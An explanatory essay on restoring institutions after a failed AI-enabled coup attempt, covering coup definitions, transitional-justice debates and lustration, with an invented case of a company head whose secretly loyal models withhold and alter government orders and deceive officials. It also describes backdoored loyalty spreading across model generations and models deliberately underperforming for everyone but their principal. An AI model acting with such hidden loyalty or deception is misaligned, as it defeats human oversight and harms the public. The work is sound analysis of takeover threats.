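# Restoring legitimacy and institutions after a failed or contained AI-assisted attempt to seize power

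## What is left to repair when an attempt to seize power fails

An AI-enabled coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group in which AI systems do work that once needed many human accomplices. Researchers have written mostly about how to prevent such a coup, and sometimes about how bad life would be after a successful one. Hardly anyone has written about an attempt that is stopped after it begins. In that case the state still exists, and so do the people who took part, the models they used and the institutions they attacked. Ordinary coups often fail, so lawyers and political scientists have often had to ask what a government should do next, and most of the useful terms come from their work.

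### Coups, self-coups and attempts that fail

Political scientists commonly use the definition of a coup from Powell and Thyne (2011). *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other elites inside the state to remove the sitting chief executive. The attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet plotters of 1991 failed by that rule because they deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. Powell and Thyne admit that the seven-day threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but they prefer it to asking whether the plotters got the government they wanted, since nobody can reliably find that out.

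They leave out self-coups (*autogolpes*), in which a sitting leader tries to take or keep power illegally, for example by shutting down the legislature. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, a handbook for American officials, lists Peru in 2022 and Senegal in 2024 among the self-coups that failed or were reversed. In *Incumbent takeovers*, Baturo and Tolstrup (2023) found many names for power grabs by sitting leaders and little agreement on the concept. A self-coup can take one evening or, as in Venezuela, years. The leadership there packed the courts and the legislature with loyalists until no real check remained. Slow self-coups seldom have a clear moment of failure, so the question of an aftermath arises mainly for sudden ones.

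Powell and Thyne also leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments have a motive to invent or exaggerate them as an excuse for repression. When they checked older lists of coups, they rejected 167 events in which nobody had openly challenged the executive. Statistics on failed coups would therefore exclude a conspiracy that investigators found hidden in an AI model before anyone had used it. They would also exclude an attempt by the head of a private company acting without allies in the state, even though company heads are a major concern for people who worry about AI-enabled coups.

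A failed attempt is one that the plotters carried out and lost. A contained attempt is one that somebody stopped, though some of its people, copies of its systems or means of action may remain in place. South Korea shows that people and means of action can remain even after a bid for power has failed. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and his bid ended when it was lifted about six hours later. A month later, the presidential security service kept dozens of investigators from detaining him in a standoff of nearly six hours, according to ABC News' *Top aide of impeached South Korean president pleads for investigators to halt*. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025. Police suspect that one of his closest aides then had some 1,000 computers at the presidential office wiped, The Korea Times (2026) reports.

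None of that required AI. After an AI-enabled attempt, a file containing the model weights may be left in place. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

### How AI could stand in for accomplices

Coup-makers have always been vulnerable because they need other people's cooperation. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher Tom Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain that soldiers dread fighting one another and want to end up on the winning side, so plotters must make everyone in the armed forces expect the coup to succeed. They take the radio station, announce that they have won, and occupy a few important buildings to make the claim believable. If nobody contradicts them, others go along. Very few soldiers are needed to start a coup; sixty were enough in Dahomey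 in 1967, and ten in Ghana in 1981. But they rely on many others to stand aside, and later on civil servants, police and workers to keep the country running, and any of these people can refuse to cooperate or disclose what they know.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this dependence if it surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They name three risk factors, each of which would also change what a government finds when the attempt is over.

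An attempt to seize power may rely on an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. If drones and robots replace soldiers, and AI systems replace officials, somebody has to decide whose orders they follow. Because heads of state often formally command the armed forces, they can push, with some apparent justification, for systems that obey them. People's reluctance to carry out illegal orders would then no longer be an obstacle. If the attempt failed, there would also be fewer people to put on trial and fewer witnesses.

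Another is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition deliberately put into an AI model to advance the interests of a particular person or group, called the principal. The model appears to serve the agency that bought it. The loyalty can be a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Davidson and colleagues describe how secret loyalty might spread. A chief executive replaces staff with AI systems that openly obey the chief executive, who orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. That generation does the same to its successors, until the disposition reaches models inside ministries and weapons. In April 2025 they thought this would be very difficult to do to a prominent model unnoticed, because the work was laborious and models' deception was still crude. They expected automated AI research to remove the first obstacle and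 better models to remove the second.

Davidson thinks, as he says in the interview, that secret loyalties in a tenth of an automated force could be enough to seize power, provided the other nine-tenths do nothing in a constitutional crisis. If that is right, a clean-up that catches most of the compromised systems may still leave enough of them for another attempt.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to powerful systems. A few executives or officials might have AI abilities in hacking, strategy or weapons design that nobody else has. The industry's supply chain is already concentrated. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These figures don't directly measure who can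 use the best models. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow inside the companies too, once AI does the research and few human researchers need the strongest systems. Officials who defeat a plot might then be unable to examine what the plotters built, because nobody outside the company would have the skill or the tools.

Obedient AI systems, secret loyalties and exclusive access reinforce one another. Obedient systems can be used to build secretly loyal ones, and better AI research helps to hide the loyalty. A secretly loyal model can also work at full strength for its principal and deliberately do worse for everybody else, which in effect gives the principal exclusive access to its full capabilities.

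The likelihood of all this is uncertain. *Extreme power concentration*, a career-advice profile from 80,000 Hours, ranks the wider problem among the most pressing in the world, but also lists reasons power might not become so concentrated. Cheaper ways of making strong models could multiply the companies that have them, and commercial competition could keep publicly available models close to the best. Defenders would then have comparable systems, and the repair would look more like the repair after an ordinary coup. Davidson and colleagues also propose safeguards, including audits and the use of several independent suppliers, that apply as much to a second attempt as to a first.

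### How this differs from the fall of a regime

Societies have various measures for dealing with grave political wrongs. Scholars call these measures transitional justice because many of them developed during transitions out of dictatorship or civil war.

Trials determine who is guilty and how they are punished. An amnesty bars or ends punishment for a class of offences, while a pardon does the same for named people already charged or convicted. An inquiry investigates what happened and publishes its findings, often with no power to punish. Vetting means checking office-holders individually and removing or barring those found unfit. Lustration is vetting by statute for ties to a former regime, and has been used mainly in post-communist Europe. A purge is mass removal from office without individual proof or a fair hearing, and badly run vetting can turn into one. Reparations compensate the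 people who were harmed, and institutional reform changes the rules or bodies that allowed the harm.

A government that has just survived a coup attempt can use all of these, but its situation differs from that of a government that has just replaced a dictatorship.

After a failed attempt, the courts and the constitution are still there. About a week after Yoon declared martial law, South Korean police searched the presidential office with a warrant that named the sitting president as the suspect (DW, 2024). In Brazil, a Supreme Court panel convicted Jair Bolsonaro, a former president, of attempting a coup after his defeat in the 2022 election, and gave him a prison term of 27 years and three months (PBS News). Neither country had to found a new legal order first. A surviving democracy can usually apply the law that was in force at the time of the attempt, whereas a new one often has to explain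 why it punishes acts that the old regime permitted.

The intended victims also hold power. The legislature that the plotters meant to close will write any amnesty, and the government they meant to overthrow may choose the prosecutors. The case may be heard by judges they meant to dismiss or worse. This makes punishment feasible, but it also gives the accused a serious argument about fairness and gives the government an opportunity to invent plots. Powell and Thyne's reason for distrusting reports of plots applies fully when a government announces that it has found a hidden loyalty in a model that no outsider may inspect.

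Lustration laws dealt with regimes in which very many people had collaborated, but an AI-enabled plot may have had only a handful of members. With so few people to try, the usual argument for amnesty, that the courts could never try everyone, is much weaker. However, each member is also more valuable as a source, because perhaps nobody else knows how the models were trained or where the copies are.

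Finally, the AI systems used in the attempt still exist, and conventional cases offer little guidance on what to do with them. A government can disband a disloyal regiment and send the soldiers home, but it can't retire a model without finding every copy of its weights, since any copy works as well as the original. Agencies that were running on the model may also need it right away to keep paying pensions.

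These differences affect both legitimacy and public trust, which people often confuse. Legitimacy is an institution's rightful claim to obedience, and public trust is the belief that the institution will act as it should. After a failed coup, an institution can still be legitimate but lose the public's trust. For example, a tax office that ran on secretly loyal models is still the lawful tax office, but a citizen could reasonably doubt its assessments. Conversely, the officials who stopped the plot may have enormous public trust but no lawful claim to keep the emergency powers they used.

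### An invented case

The following case is hypothetical, and its people and numbers correspond to no real company or country.

The head of an AI company and five associates have made the company's models secretly loyal to the head. Twelve government agencies use the models daily. On the first day of the attempt, the models start withholding some orders, altering others, and telling officials in each agency that the rest of the government has already accepted a new leadership. On the fourth day, officials discover the deception, cut the models off and arrest the six. Investigators then learn that forty members of the company's staff knew something. One had seen an odd instruction, and another had heard a remark and let it go. The other 3,000 staff knew nothing. Nobody yet knows how many copies of the models' weights exist.

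The attempt failed because the plotters did not hold power for seven days, but it is only contained because copies of the AI may still be at large. Powell and Thyne would probably not count it as a coup attempt, since the leader came from outside the state. The six and the forty together make up about 1.5 per cent of the company's staff. A government that barred everyone who had worked there would punish about 65 innocent people for each person who knew anything.

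### What there is to go on

No AI-enabled coup attempt appears to be on record. The closest example from a recent self-coup involves only questions to a chatbot. Investigators accuse Lee Kwang-woo, a senior bodyguard of South Korean President Yoon, of asking ChatGPT about martial law and dissolving the National Assembly two hours before the declaration, according to Gizmodo's *Investigators Say South Korean President's Bodyguard Asked ChatGPT About 'Martial Law'* (2025). Lee's lawyer says he asked after the declaration. In either case, the chatbot did not take over anyone's role in the attempt, but its log may be evidence of who knew what, and when.

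A case from Mexico is closer in method, though it had nothing to do with a coup. OODA Loop's *AI-Driven Cyberattack on Mexico Couldn’t Breach OT Systems* (2026) describes how a few hackers used AI to attack at least nine government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026, including the federal tax authority and the National Electoral Institute. They stole a great deal of data but failed to get from office networks into the systems that run physical equipment. The case shows that a very small group with AI can already break into many agencies at once, but not that it could govern through them.

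Most of the evidence on what follows an attempt to seize power comes from conventional coups. The Council on Foreign Relations counts more than 490 since 1950, including failures, but the evidence is thinner than that number suggests. Timoneda notes that about half of all attempts since 1946 failed, but nearly three-quarters of all attempts took place in dictatorships, and scholars have only started to study what failed ones lead to. Lessons from how a dictator treats mutinous officers may not apply to a democracy dealing with a software company. Researchers have run experiments with deliberately compromised AI models, but few people study the politics. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people who work on AI-driven concentration of power at all, and the LessWrong essay *Extreme power concentration* names just three organisations as doing most of that work.

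### Four tasks, and the positions on them

The government in the invented case has to deal with the people who took part, the AI systems, the public's trust in the twelve agencies, and the risk of a second attempt. Countries that have had conventional coups are more likely to have further ones, a pattern scholars call the coup trap.

Some argue that the state must prosecute everyone who took part, since an unpunished coup invites the next. Others favour leniency, at least for lesser figures and for those who disclose what they know. People also disagree about whether to remove the forty, make them testify, or leave them alone. As for the AI systems, some would retire every model that the company ever made, while others would test and repair them, because the agencies depend on them and hasty deletion destroys evidence.

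People disagree about how much to disclose in order to restore trust. A full public account lets citizens judge for themselves, but it may also teach imitators how the plotters did it. People also disagree about how to prevent a second attempt. Some want stronger powers for the government that stopped the first. Critics fear those powers could lead to a self-coup, and would rather spread control over AI so widely that no small group, in or out of office, could try again.

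Nobody can settle these disputes one at a time. Suppose one of the five associates offers to lead investigators to a hidden copy of the weights in return for immunity. Accepting would help secure the systems and might prevent a second attempt, but it would also let a plotter go free just after the public learned what the plotters did to its tax office. Whether to accept depends on how well punishment deters and whether investigators could find the copy without help.

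## Prosecution or amnesty for those who took part

Much of the argument over whether to punish people who abused state power goes back to a 1991 exchange in the *Yale Law Journal*. Diane Orentlicher, an American human rights lawyer, argued that a new government has a duty to prosecute the worst crimes of the regime before it. Carlos Nino, an Argentine legal philosopher who had advised President Raúl Alfonsín during such prosecutions, replied that such a duty would have made his government's work harder. Both were writing about regimes that had tortured and killed on a large scale. A government that has stopped an AI-enabled coup is in a different position, so some of their arguments fit it better than others.

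### The case for prosecution

Orentlicher's main argument for trials in *Settling Accounts* is that if a government can't use the law against brutality that everybody knows about, people will stop expecting the law to be enforced at all, and it will deter nobody. She also thinks that trials, by exposing and condemning what happened, make citizens less willing to go along with the next attempt. Some critics object that punishing a past crime does nothing to prevent it. Orentlicher answers that all criminal law punishes people after the crime in order to deter others.

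Her argument from equality is that trials show no group is above the law. A government that drops a prosecution because the army objects gives the army a veto, which it may use again on other matters. The same reasoning applies to a company whose models the state needs to pay pensions.

People who oppose trials often propose an official inquiry instead. Orentlicher values inquiries, but she thinks offering one as a replacement for punishment amounts to admitting that the courts are powerless against the worst crimes. She also thinks only a court can produce the most authoritative account of what happened.

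She reads international law as obliging states to investigate torture, extra-legal killings and forced disappearances, and to prosecute the people responsible. In her view, a state can meet this duty with a limited programme of trials, preferably of those who designed the system of violence or committed its most notorious crimes, but it breaches the duty if it prosecutes no one.

Orentlicher wants prosecution to be a legal duty because she distrusts governments that say they are too weak to prosecute. Officials under President Corazon Aquino of the Philippines said that trying Ferdinand Marcos's officers would have been political suicide. Orentlicher thinks Aquino was strong enough to do it in her first months in office. Aquino's government spared the officers and still faced seven coup attempts in five years. Orentlicher would excuse a government that faces a serious threat to the life of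 the nation, but not one that faces only grumbling or insubordination among soldiers.

In *Accountability for Past Abuses*, Méndez similarly starts with what the state owes to victims and to society, and only then asks what the circumstances of a transition prevent it from doing. Under this approach, leniency is what needs to be justified.

Sikkink and Kim (2013), in *The Justice Cascade*, argue that the expectation that officials will be held personally accountable for abuses spread from country to country. Before the 1970s, officials hardly ever were. Then Greece and Portugal tried some of theirs, Argentina tried its former military rulers in 1985, and activists who were blocked at home went to foreign courts, which led to General Augusto Pinochet's arrest in London in 1998. Governments copied one another, and were most likely to copy countries that shared their language or culture. Under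 the norm that emerged, torture and summary execution can never be legitimate acts of state, and the individuals who commit them should stand trial and are entitled to a fair one. Sikkink told History News Network that she doesn't mean justice is now done everywhere, only that the expectation has gained legitimacy. If she is right about how norms spread, the first country to deal with a failed AI-enabled coup will set an example for others, whatever it decides.

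### Nino's reply, and what happened in Argentina

In *The Duty to Punish Past Abuses of Human Rights Put Into Context*, Nino first considers the argument from equality. He says only one theory of punishment, which he calls mandatory retribution, requires the state to punish every offender alike. It holds that every crime must receive a proportionate punishment whatever the consequences. He thinks almost nobody would defend this view after a moment's thought if it were clear that punishing would probably provoke similar or worse abuses.

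On nearly every other theory, punishment is a policy that serves a collective goal, and victims have no right to have somebody else punished. Nino borrows a distinction from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. If a government hands out contraceptives because people have a right to control whether they have children, it must give them to everyone in the same situation. If it hands them out to slow population growth, it can favour some people over others and stop when growth has slowed. Nino thinks punishment is like the population policy, so a convicted general can't complain that a colonel went free, as long as the selection serves the goal and doesn't rest on something like race.

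This answers the general, but it is a weaker answer to citizens who notice that the people who go free are always the powerful ones. When Alfonsín's successor, Carlos Menem, pardoned even the men who had organised the terror, Nino himself objected that blanket pardons confirm the impression that the law never applies to the powerful.

His main evidence comes from Argentina. Alfonsín took office in December 1983 and planned to try the commanders who gave the orders and the officers who committed the worst excesses, while sparing those who had only obeyed. The army was united against the trials, and he had no other army to back them. Congress then amended his bill to deny the defence of following orders to anyone who had committed an "atrocious" act. Almost any act in that war might count as atrocious, so hundreds of officers could no longer tell whether they were safe from prosecution.

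The courts tried and convicted the leaders, but the remaining cases dragged on for years. In December 1986 Alfonsín asked Congress for a law that allowed only sixty more days for new indictments. The law backfired because courts that had been delaying their cases hurried to meet the deadline, leaving prosecutors with more than 450 defendants. At Easter 1987 some officers refused to appear in court and barricaded themselves in a garrison. Congress then made obedience to orders a complete defence for all ranks without decision-making power. When the mutineers tried again in 1988, most of the army helped to put them down. Nino argues that this was because fear of trial no longer held the officers together.

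Nino thought that much of the damage came from uncertainty. The officers expected hundreds or thousands of trials, and human rights groups expected a secret amnesty. He writes that both could have relaxed if they had believed that the government meant to try between thirty and sixty people. He thought an international duty to prosecute, which he called "too blunt an instrument", would not have helped, because foreign condemnation would have weakened Alfonsín without affecting the mutineers.

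In *A Reply to Professor Nino*, Orentlicher says Nino attributed other people's demands to her. She says that she never asked for everyone to be tried, and that international law makes exceptions for governments that would fall if they prosecuted. She thinks Argentina's mistake was to back away from cases it had already begun, which made the government look too weak to punish people it believed guilty. In the Philippines, Aquino's advisers had told Orentlicher privately that trials would be destabilising, but several years later the same people told her they wished somebody had pressed them to prosecute.

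Events after 1991 partly supported each of them. Argentine democracy survived, as Nino had hoped, but in 2003 both houses of Congress voted to annul the laws that had protected the officers. *Impunity Reconsidered* (Nazareno 2020) describes a remarkable wave of trials over the following years. This history fits Sikkink and Kim's finding that the balance of power between old and new elites helps explain whether a country holds trials at once, but matters less over time. A government that can't safely prosecute now may be able to do so in ten years, provided it hasn't promised not to.

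### When the losers are still dangerous

In *The Third Wave*, the American political scientist Samuel Huntington turned similar reasoning into instructions for new democracies, which Dean (2009) sets out in *Expert Advice On Dealing With A Prior Administration's Use of Torture*. Huntington advises against prosecuting the old rulers if they led or negotiated the transition, because the political damage will outweigh any moral gains. If the old regime collapsed or its opponents overthrew it, the new government may prosecute the leaders, but it should do so within a year and make clear that it will not prosecute the middle and lower ranks. In every case, the new government should find a way to give a full public account of the crimes.

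Huntington also believed that justice in new democracies "comes quickly or it does not come at all". Argentina's later trials seem to contradict this. Sikkink and Walling (2007), in *The Impact of Human Rights Trials in Latin America*, tested the broader pessimism about trials and found no sign that they had undermined democracy in Latin America. They also found that countries seldom choose between prosecution and amnesty as cleanly as the debate assumes. Every country in the Americas that set up a truth commission also held trials, and many had amnesties too.

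Snyder and Vinjamuri (2003), in *Trials and Errors*, make a more general argument for caution: "Justice does not lead; it follows." Courts can enforce norms only where a stable political coalition and competent institutions already support them. Building that coalition may require a bargain with *spoilers*, people strong enough to wreck the new order if it threatens them. A government that faces spoilers must either gather enough force to contain them or offer a deal that leaves them "weak but secure".

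In one of their examples, a 2001 peace settlement in Macedonia gave ethnic Albanian rebels an amnesty for everything except crimes that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia could prosecute. When the tribunal decided to investigate, the rebels destroyed evidence of mass graves, and Slavic hardliners used that as a pretext to resume fighting.

Snyder and Vinjamuri's wider evidence, from thirty-two civil wars, is mixed, and they admit that their measure of success is blunt. Some of the countries that did well had amnesties, and others had trials without amnesties. Sikkink and Kim, using a larger set of countries, found that trials did not make repression worse, even where there had been civil war. Snyder and Vinjamuri do say that a government can try violators who are too weak to derail the rule of law. They mention Greece after its military junta fell in 1974 as a country whose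 institutions may already have been strong enough to do this.

### Amnesty with conditions

Some lawyers favour conditional amnesties. Louise Mallinder and Tom Hadden of the University of Ulster convened the experts who wrote the *Belfast Guidelines on Amnesty and Accountability* (2013), which reject the view that international law forbids amnesty. The experts treat prosecution as one of several forms of accountability. When there are far more suspects than the courts can try, a government might give minor offenders an amnesty so that prosecutors can concentrate on a few serious cases. It could also require applicants to testify to a truth commission or public inquiry, or to contribute to reparations. Snyder and Vinjamuri, who are generally sceptical of truth commissions, think the commissions have been useful mainly when linked to amnesties, as in South Africa.

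The law on amnesties is unsettled. In March 2001 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that Peru's amnesty laws violated the American Convention on Human Rights, a ruling that Human Rights Watch's *Justice First Casualty Truth* (2001) called a landmark. In January 2014 Nepal's Supreme Court ordered the government to amend a law that allowed a truth commission to recommend amnesty, and Mallinder's *Rethinking Amnesty and Accountability* (2014) suggested that the Belfast guidelines could help with the redrafting. However, the legal scholar Miles Jackson points out that states in crisis have granted so many amnesties for crimes against humanity that, on the usual analysis, nobody can plausibly claim that customary international law forbids them. He proposes judging each amnesty by whether the state granted it during a genuine public emergency.

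### Which arguments carry over to a failed AI-enabled coup

The international duty to prosecute mostly doesn't apply to an attempt to seize power. It covers torture, killings, disappearances and other atrocities, and a group can try to seize a state without committing any of them. If the altered orders in the invented case had led police to shoot demonstrators, the duty might apply to those deaths. Otherwise international law leaves the government free to prosecute or not.

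Domestic law usually presents fewer obstacles to prosecution after a failed coup than it did in Argentina. Alfonsín's lawyers had to get around an amnesty that the military had granted itself, the jurisdiction of military courts, and a rule that put the blame for a crime on whoever had ordered it. Plotters who fail leave no such obstacles behind. Nino remarks in a footnote that the main Greek trials were for the colonels' coup and not for human rights abuses. He thinks that this, together with a less united army, explains why they ran fairly smoothly. The Greek trials are a closer precedent than the Argentine ones for charging people with seizing power.

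At most forty-six people would face trial, so limited court capacity is no reason for an amnesty either, though prosecutors might need an insider as a witness to prove who trained what.

Stability is the most important argument for leniency, but its usual basis is missing here. Nino worried about an army that had a monopoly of force and hated the trials, whereas the six organisers are in custody and command no troops. By Snyder and Vinjamuri's own test, they seem to be people whom a state can safely prosecute, unless they have kept some other means of doing harm. They also resemble the overthrown leaders whom Huntington would allow a government to try quickly.

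The argument from public condemnation seems to apply to AI-assisted attempts too, and may be stronger there, because a government can invent a hidden loyalty more easily than it can invent tanks in the street. A trial gives the defence a chance to test the evidence in public. If the government grants an amnesty before any trial, its account of the plot might never be tested.

Orentlicher notes that people easily mistake justice for vengeance when the decision to prosecute is left to unbridled discretion, and she thinks an international obligation to prosecute makes that suspicion less likely. No such obligation applies here, so the government would have to rely on a domestic safeguard, such as a prosecutor whom ministers can't instruct.

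Another argument for leniency is that it gives people a reason to surrender. Orentlicher accepts that the certainty of punishment might discourage some dictators from stepping down, but she thinks it is rarely decisive. It may matter more in a coup attempt that lasts four days. On the third day of the invented case, an associate who was losing confidence might have revealed the deception in return for a lighter sentence. Once all six are under arrest, they can no longer offer to surrender, but they can still offer information.

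### What AI plotters could still bargain with

No government is known to have bargained with defeated AI plotters, so this part of the argument cannot draw on known cases. We can still work out what the plotters might have to offer.

A hidden copy of the model's weights is the closest equivalent to a regiment loyal to the plotters. An accomplice who is still free could run it, use it for hacking, or try to get back into the agencies. Unlike soldiers, the model needs no pay and can't become demoralized. The copy may lose much of its value as newer models overtake it, so delay probably favors the government, but that helps little in the first few weeks.

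Knowledge of a backdoor's trigger is most useful to the investigators who have to repair the model, and an imprisoned associate can do little with it. The associate may also know which later models the compromised ones helped to build, and therefore which might have inherited the loyalty.

Secrets like these lose their value once someone else tells them, so if two associates know where a copy is, the first to talk gets the deal and the other has nothing left to offer. In Argentina almost no soldiers would testify, because they belonged to an institution that stood by them. Five associates in separate cells have less reason to stay silent. Prosecutors could make all five the same offer on the same morning, with a deadline.

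Investigators can check some of what a plotter tells them. They can test an alleged trigger on the model, and they can seize a disk and compare its file with copies they already have. But they can't confirm that no other copies exist. A plotter could hand over two copies and keep a third, or invent a trigger to have something to trade. An agreement should therefore reward only what investigators have confirmed, and it should lapse if a copy turns up that the plotter knew about and didn't disclose.

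The plotter also has reason to distrust the government. Snyder and Vinjamuri complain that courts and legislatures have made amnesties less credible by later overriding them, citing Argentina and the Pinochet case. An associate who knew this history might keep one copy as insurance, which the deal was supposed to prevent. So it makes sense to offer terms that a later government would have little wish to undo. A shorter sentence for one named person, approved by a judge in open court, is more likely to last than complete immunity. Vinjamuri (2017) has since argued that such compromises should have strong support among the people the violence affected most. In the invented case, the nearest equivalent is the citizens who depend on the twelve agencies.

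Orentlicher's point about vetoes is a serious objection to any such deal. If plotters can trade hidden weights for freedom, the next group will hide some before they start. The best reply is to distinguish between rewarding someone for revealing another person's copy and rewarding someone for not using their own. The government can do this by offering the deal to the associates but not to the head of the company. An associate who reveals where the head hid a copy makes the next conspiracy riskier, because its leader will have to wonder who might do the same. Letting the head trade a copy for freedom would show future leaders that the method works.

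### The six organisers and the forty staff

The two camps hardly differ on whether to prosecute the head of the company. Orentlicher wants trials for those most responsible. Nino defended Alfonsín's limits partly because they made it possible to punish the main culprits, and Huntington would let a government try the leaders of an overthrown regime. The government in the invented case should prosecute the head, and the arguments for leniency give it little reason not to.

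The camps could disagree about the five associates, but Orentlicher's argument allows a deal. She asks for a limited programme of trials and rules out wholesale impunity, so a reduced sentence for one associate who leads investigators to the weights would be consistent with her position. She also notes that a pardon, unlike an amnesty, typically leaves the conviction standing. The associate could plead guilty, explain in court how the group had trained the models, and then serve a few years instead of twenty. This would expose the crimes and clearly condemn them, which Nino thought matters more for public awareness than how many people go to prison.

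Investigators need the copy within days, but a trial takes months. The prosecutor would have to promise a cap on the sentence in writing before anyone had checked the associate's story, and make the promise depend on what the checks find.

It isn't clear that most of the forty committed a crime. One saw an odd instruction, and another heard a remark and didn't question it. Nino believed that the state may punish people only if they acted voluntarily and knew that the act made them liable to punishment. Unless the law already required staff to report what they saw, anyone who only kept quiet doesn't meet that condition. Even Alfonsín's original plan, which dealt with torture and murder, would have spared most people who carried out orders, and the forty didn't carry out any.

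A supporter of prosecution could answer that silence matters more in an AI-enabled plot than in an ordinary one, because so few people are involved that each person who notices something is one of the few safeguards left. If silence goes unpunished, the next group of staff will keep quiet too. That is a good reason to pass a law requiring staff to report such things in future, but it doesn't justify threatening these forty, each of whom knows part of what investigators need to learn. Frightened people delete messages, much as the Macedonian rebels destroyed the evidence of their graves once the tribunal took an interest.

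A conditional amnesty suits the forty. The government could announce in the first week that nobody who gives a full account by a fixed date will be charged for failing to report what they noticed. The offer would not cover anyone who actively helped the six or who lied. Argentina's experience suggests that the government should state the limits early and keep to them, since officers who might have accepted the trial of their commanders rebelled when they couldn't tell who would be charged next. If investigators find that three or four of the forty did more than notice, they could still charge those few, because each person's protection depends on their own account.

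The worst situation is that only the head knows where the last copy is. Snyder and Vinjamuri would tell the government to contain the threat or make a deal. Containment might be possible if the twelve agencies have stopped using the company's models and changed every password and key those models could have seen. A stray copy could then do much less harm, and the government could refuse to bargain. If the government can't protect the agencies in time, it may have to offer the head something, and a shorter sentence after a conviction would concede less than an amnesty.

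## Removing people from office and disclosing what they did

Promising not to charge the forty staff doesn't settle whether they should go back to training models that ministries rely on. A criminal conviction requires proof of a crime, but an employer can have good reason to keep someone out of a sensitive job without such proof. Some people therefore think most participants in an attack on the state should lose their posts or have their actions made public, but not go to prison. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of legislators from across the continent, took roughly this view of former communist officials in a 1996 resolution, which the European Court of Human Rights later relied on in *Polyakh and Others v. Ukraine* (2019). The resolution leaves punishment to the criminal courts and treats vetting as a way to protect a democracy from officials it can't trust with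 power.

### Dismissal, exposure and confession

*Lustration and Transitional Justice* (David 2011) compares how the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland dealt with officials who had ties to the communist regime, especially its secret police.

The Czechs chose dismissal, under a 1991 Czechoslovak law that listed senior posts in government, the army, the courts and state broadcasting. Anyone who held or wanted one of these posts needed a certificate from the interior ministry showing whether the secret police files named them as a collaborator. If the files did, the employer had to dismiss the person or move them to a lesser post, even if they admitted collaborating.

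Hungary relied on exposure rather than dismissal. Under a 1994 law, panels of judges searched secret police files for people in prominent positions. When a panel found a tie, it told the official privately and kept the finding secret if they resigned. If they refused, the panel published the finding, but they could stay in office and face public opinion.

From 1997, Poland required senior officials and candidates for office to declare whether they had worked with the communist secret services. The law did not punish those who admitted it, and they could keep their posts, but their admissions became public. If a court found that an official had falsely denied it, the official lost the post and couldn't hold another for ten years.

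David sets out the arguments about dismissal, exposure and confession. Supporters of dismissal think that people who served the old regime won't change, and that removing them shows citizens that the state has broken with its past. Critics answer that the communists also purged their opponents, so dismissal looks like a continuation of the old practice. Exposure lets the public monitor tainted officials. The Hungarian philosopher János Kis thought it might reduce mistrust without creating trust, and Václav Havel and Adam Michnik, both former dissidents, doubted that secret police files were reliable. Officials who confess also admit that their conduct was wrong, though David notes that a confession may not seem genuine if it comes after exposure. He expected all three methods to raise trust in government, and tested this with surveys in 2007.

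The company in the invented case has access logs and staff messages rather than a secret police archive, and the six organisers may have edited both. Dismissal and exposure depend on such records, but rewarding confession can reveal what nobody wrote down or somebody deleted. This favours the Polish design for the forty, provided they speak before investigators find out about them.

### The danger of hidden ties

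In *After Authoritarianism*, Monika Nalepa, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, distinguishes transparency measures from purges. Transparency measures uncover people who collaborated in secret, while purges fire people whose collaboration was already publicly known. The distinction matters because only secret collaborators can be blackmailed with the threat of exposure.

Ang and Nalepa, in *Can Transitional Justice Improve the Quality of Representation in New Democracies?*, give the example of Lech Wałęsa, Poland's president from 1990 to 1995. In February 2016 the widow of a former communist secret police chief produced a file indicating that Wałęsa had been an informer in the 1970s. Poland had no lustration programme while he was president, so the police chief could have threatened to release the file unless Wałęsa dropped certain policies. Ang and Nalepa don't show that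 the police chief made such a threat, but they point out that voters had no way of knowing whether he had.

They model this as a game between a politician and a former secret police officer. The officer knows whether he has a damaging file, but the politician knows only the probability, π, that he does. Policy runs from 0, which the politician and the voters want, to 1, which the officer wants. The politician loses *x*² by conceding policy *x* and would lose *F* if exposed. A politician who is sure that the file exists will concede up to √*F*, where the two losses are equal. A politician who knows only the probability will concede up to √(π*F*). If *F* is 0.16 and π is 0.25, the politician will concede up to 0.4 when sure and 0.2 when unsure.

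If an officer without a file stays silent, policy remains at 0 and his loss is 1. If he bluffs and the politician concedes *x*, his loss is (1 − *x*)² + *c*, where *c* is the added loss from making an empty threat. When *c* is 0.7, bluffing leaves him worse off than silence, even if it wins a concession of 0.4. Only officers with files make demands, so the politician believes them and concedes 0.4, but this happens only a quarter of the time. When *c* is 0.3, bluffing leaves an officer without a file better off, even if it wins only 0.2. Every officer then makes a demand, and the politician concedes 0.2 every time. Lowering *c* from 0.7 to 0.3 therefore doubles the average departure from what voters want, from 0.1 to 0.2. For values of *c* in between, officers without files bluff some of the time.

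Lustration lowers π, because it leaves fewer files in private hands. This makes blackmail rarer if officers have much to lose by bluffing, and otherwise reduces what each demand extracts. In the model, the more voters despise former informers, the higher *F* is, and the more a blackmailer can get. The model also assumes that an officer loses nothing by carrying out his threat. In practice he would lose his only leverage, so politicians could probably ignore some threats.

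Ang and Nalepa tested the argument on about 300 political parties, using their own records of lustration in 84 countries. They scored each country by how many of its legislative and judicial moves had advanced lustration. They compared these scores with experts' ratings of how united each party was and how much weight it gave to policy. Parties in the country with the highest lustration score were rated about 0.17 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than parties in countries that had attempted none. This fits the theory, but the data cover only one point in time, so countries that already had better parties may have passed more lustration laws. The score also counts political moves rather than the number of people checked.

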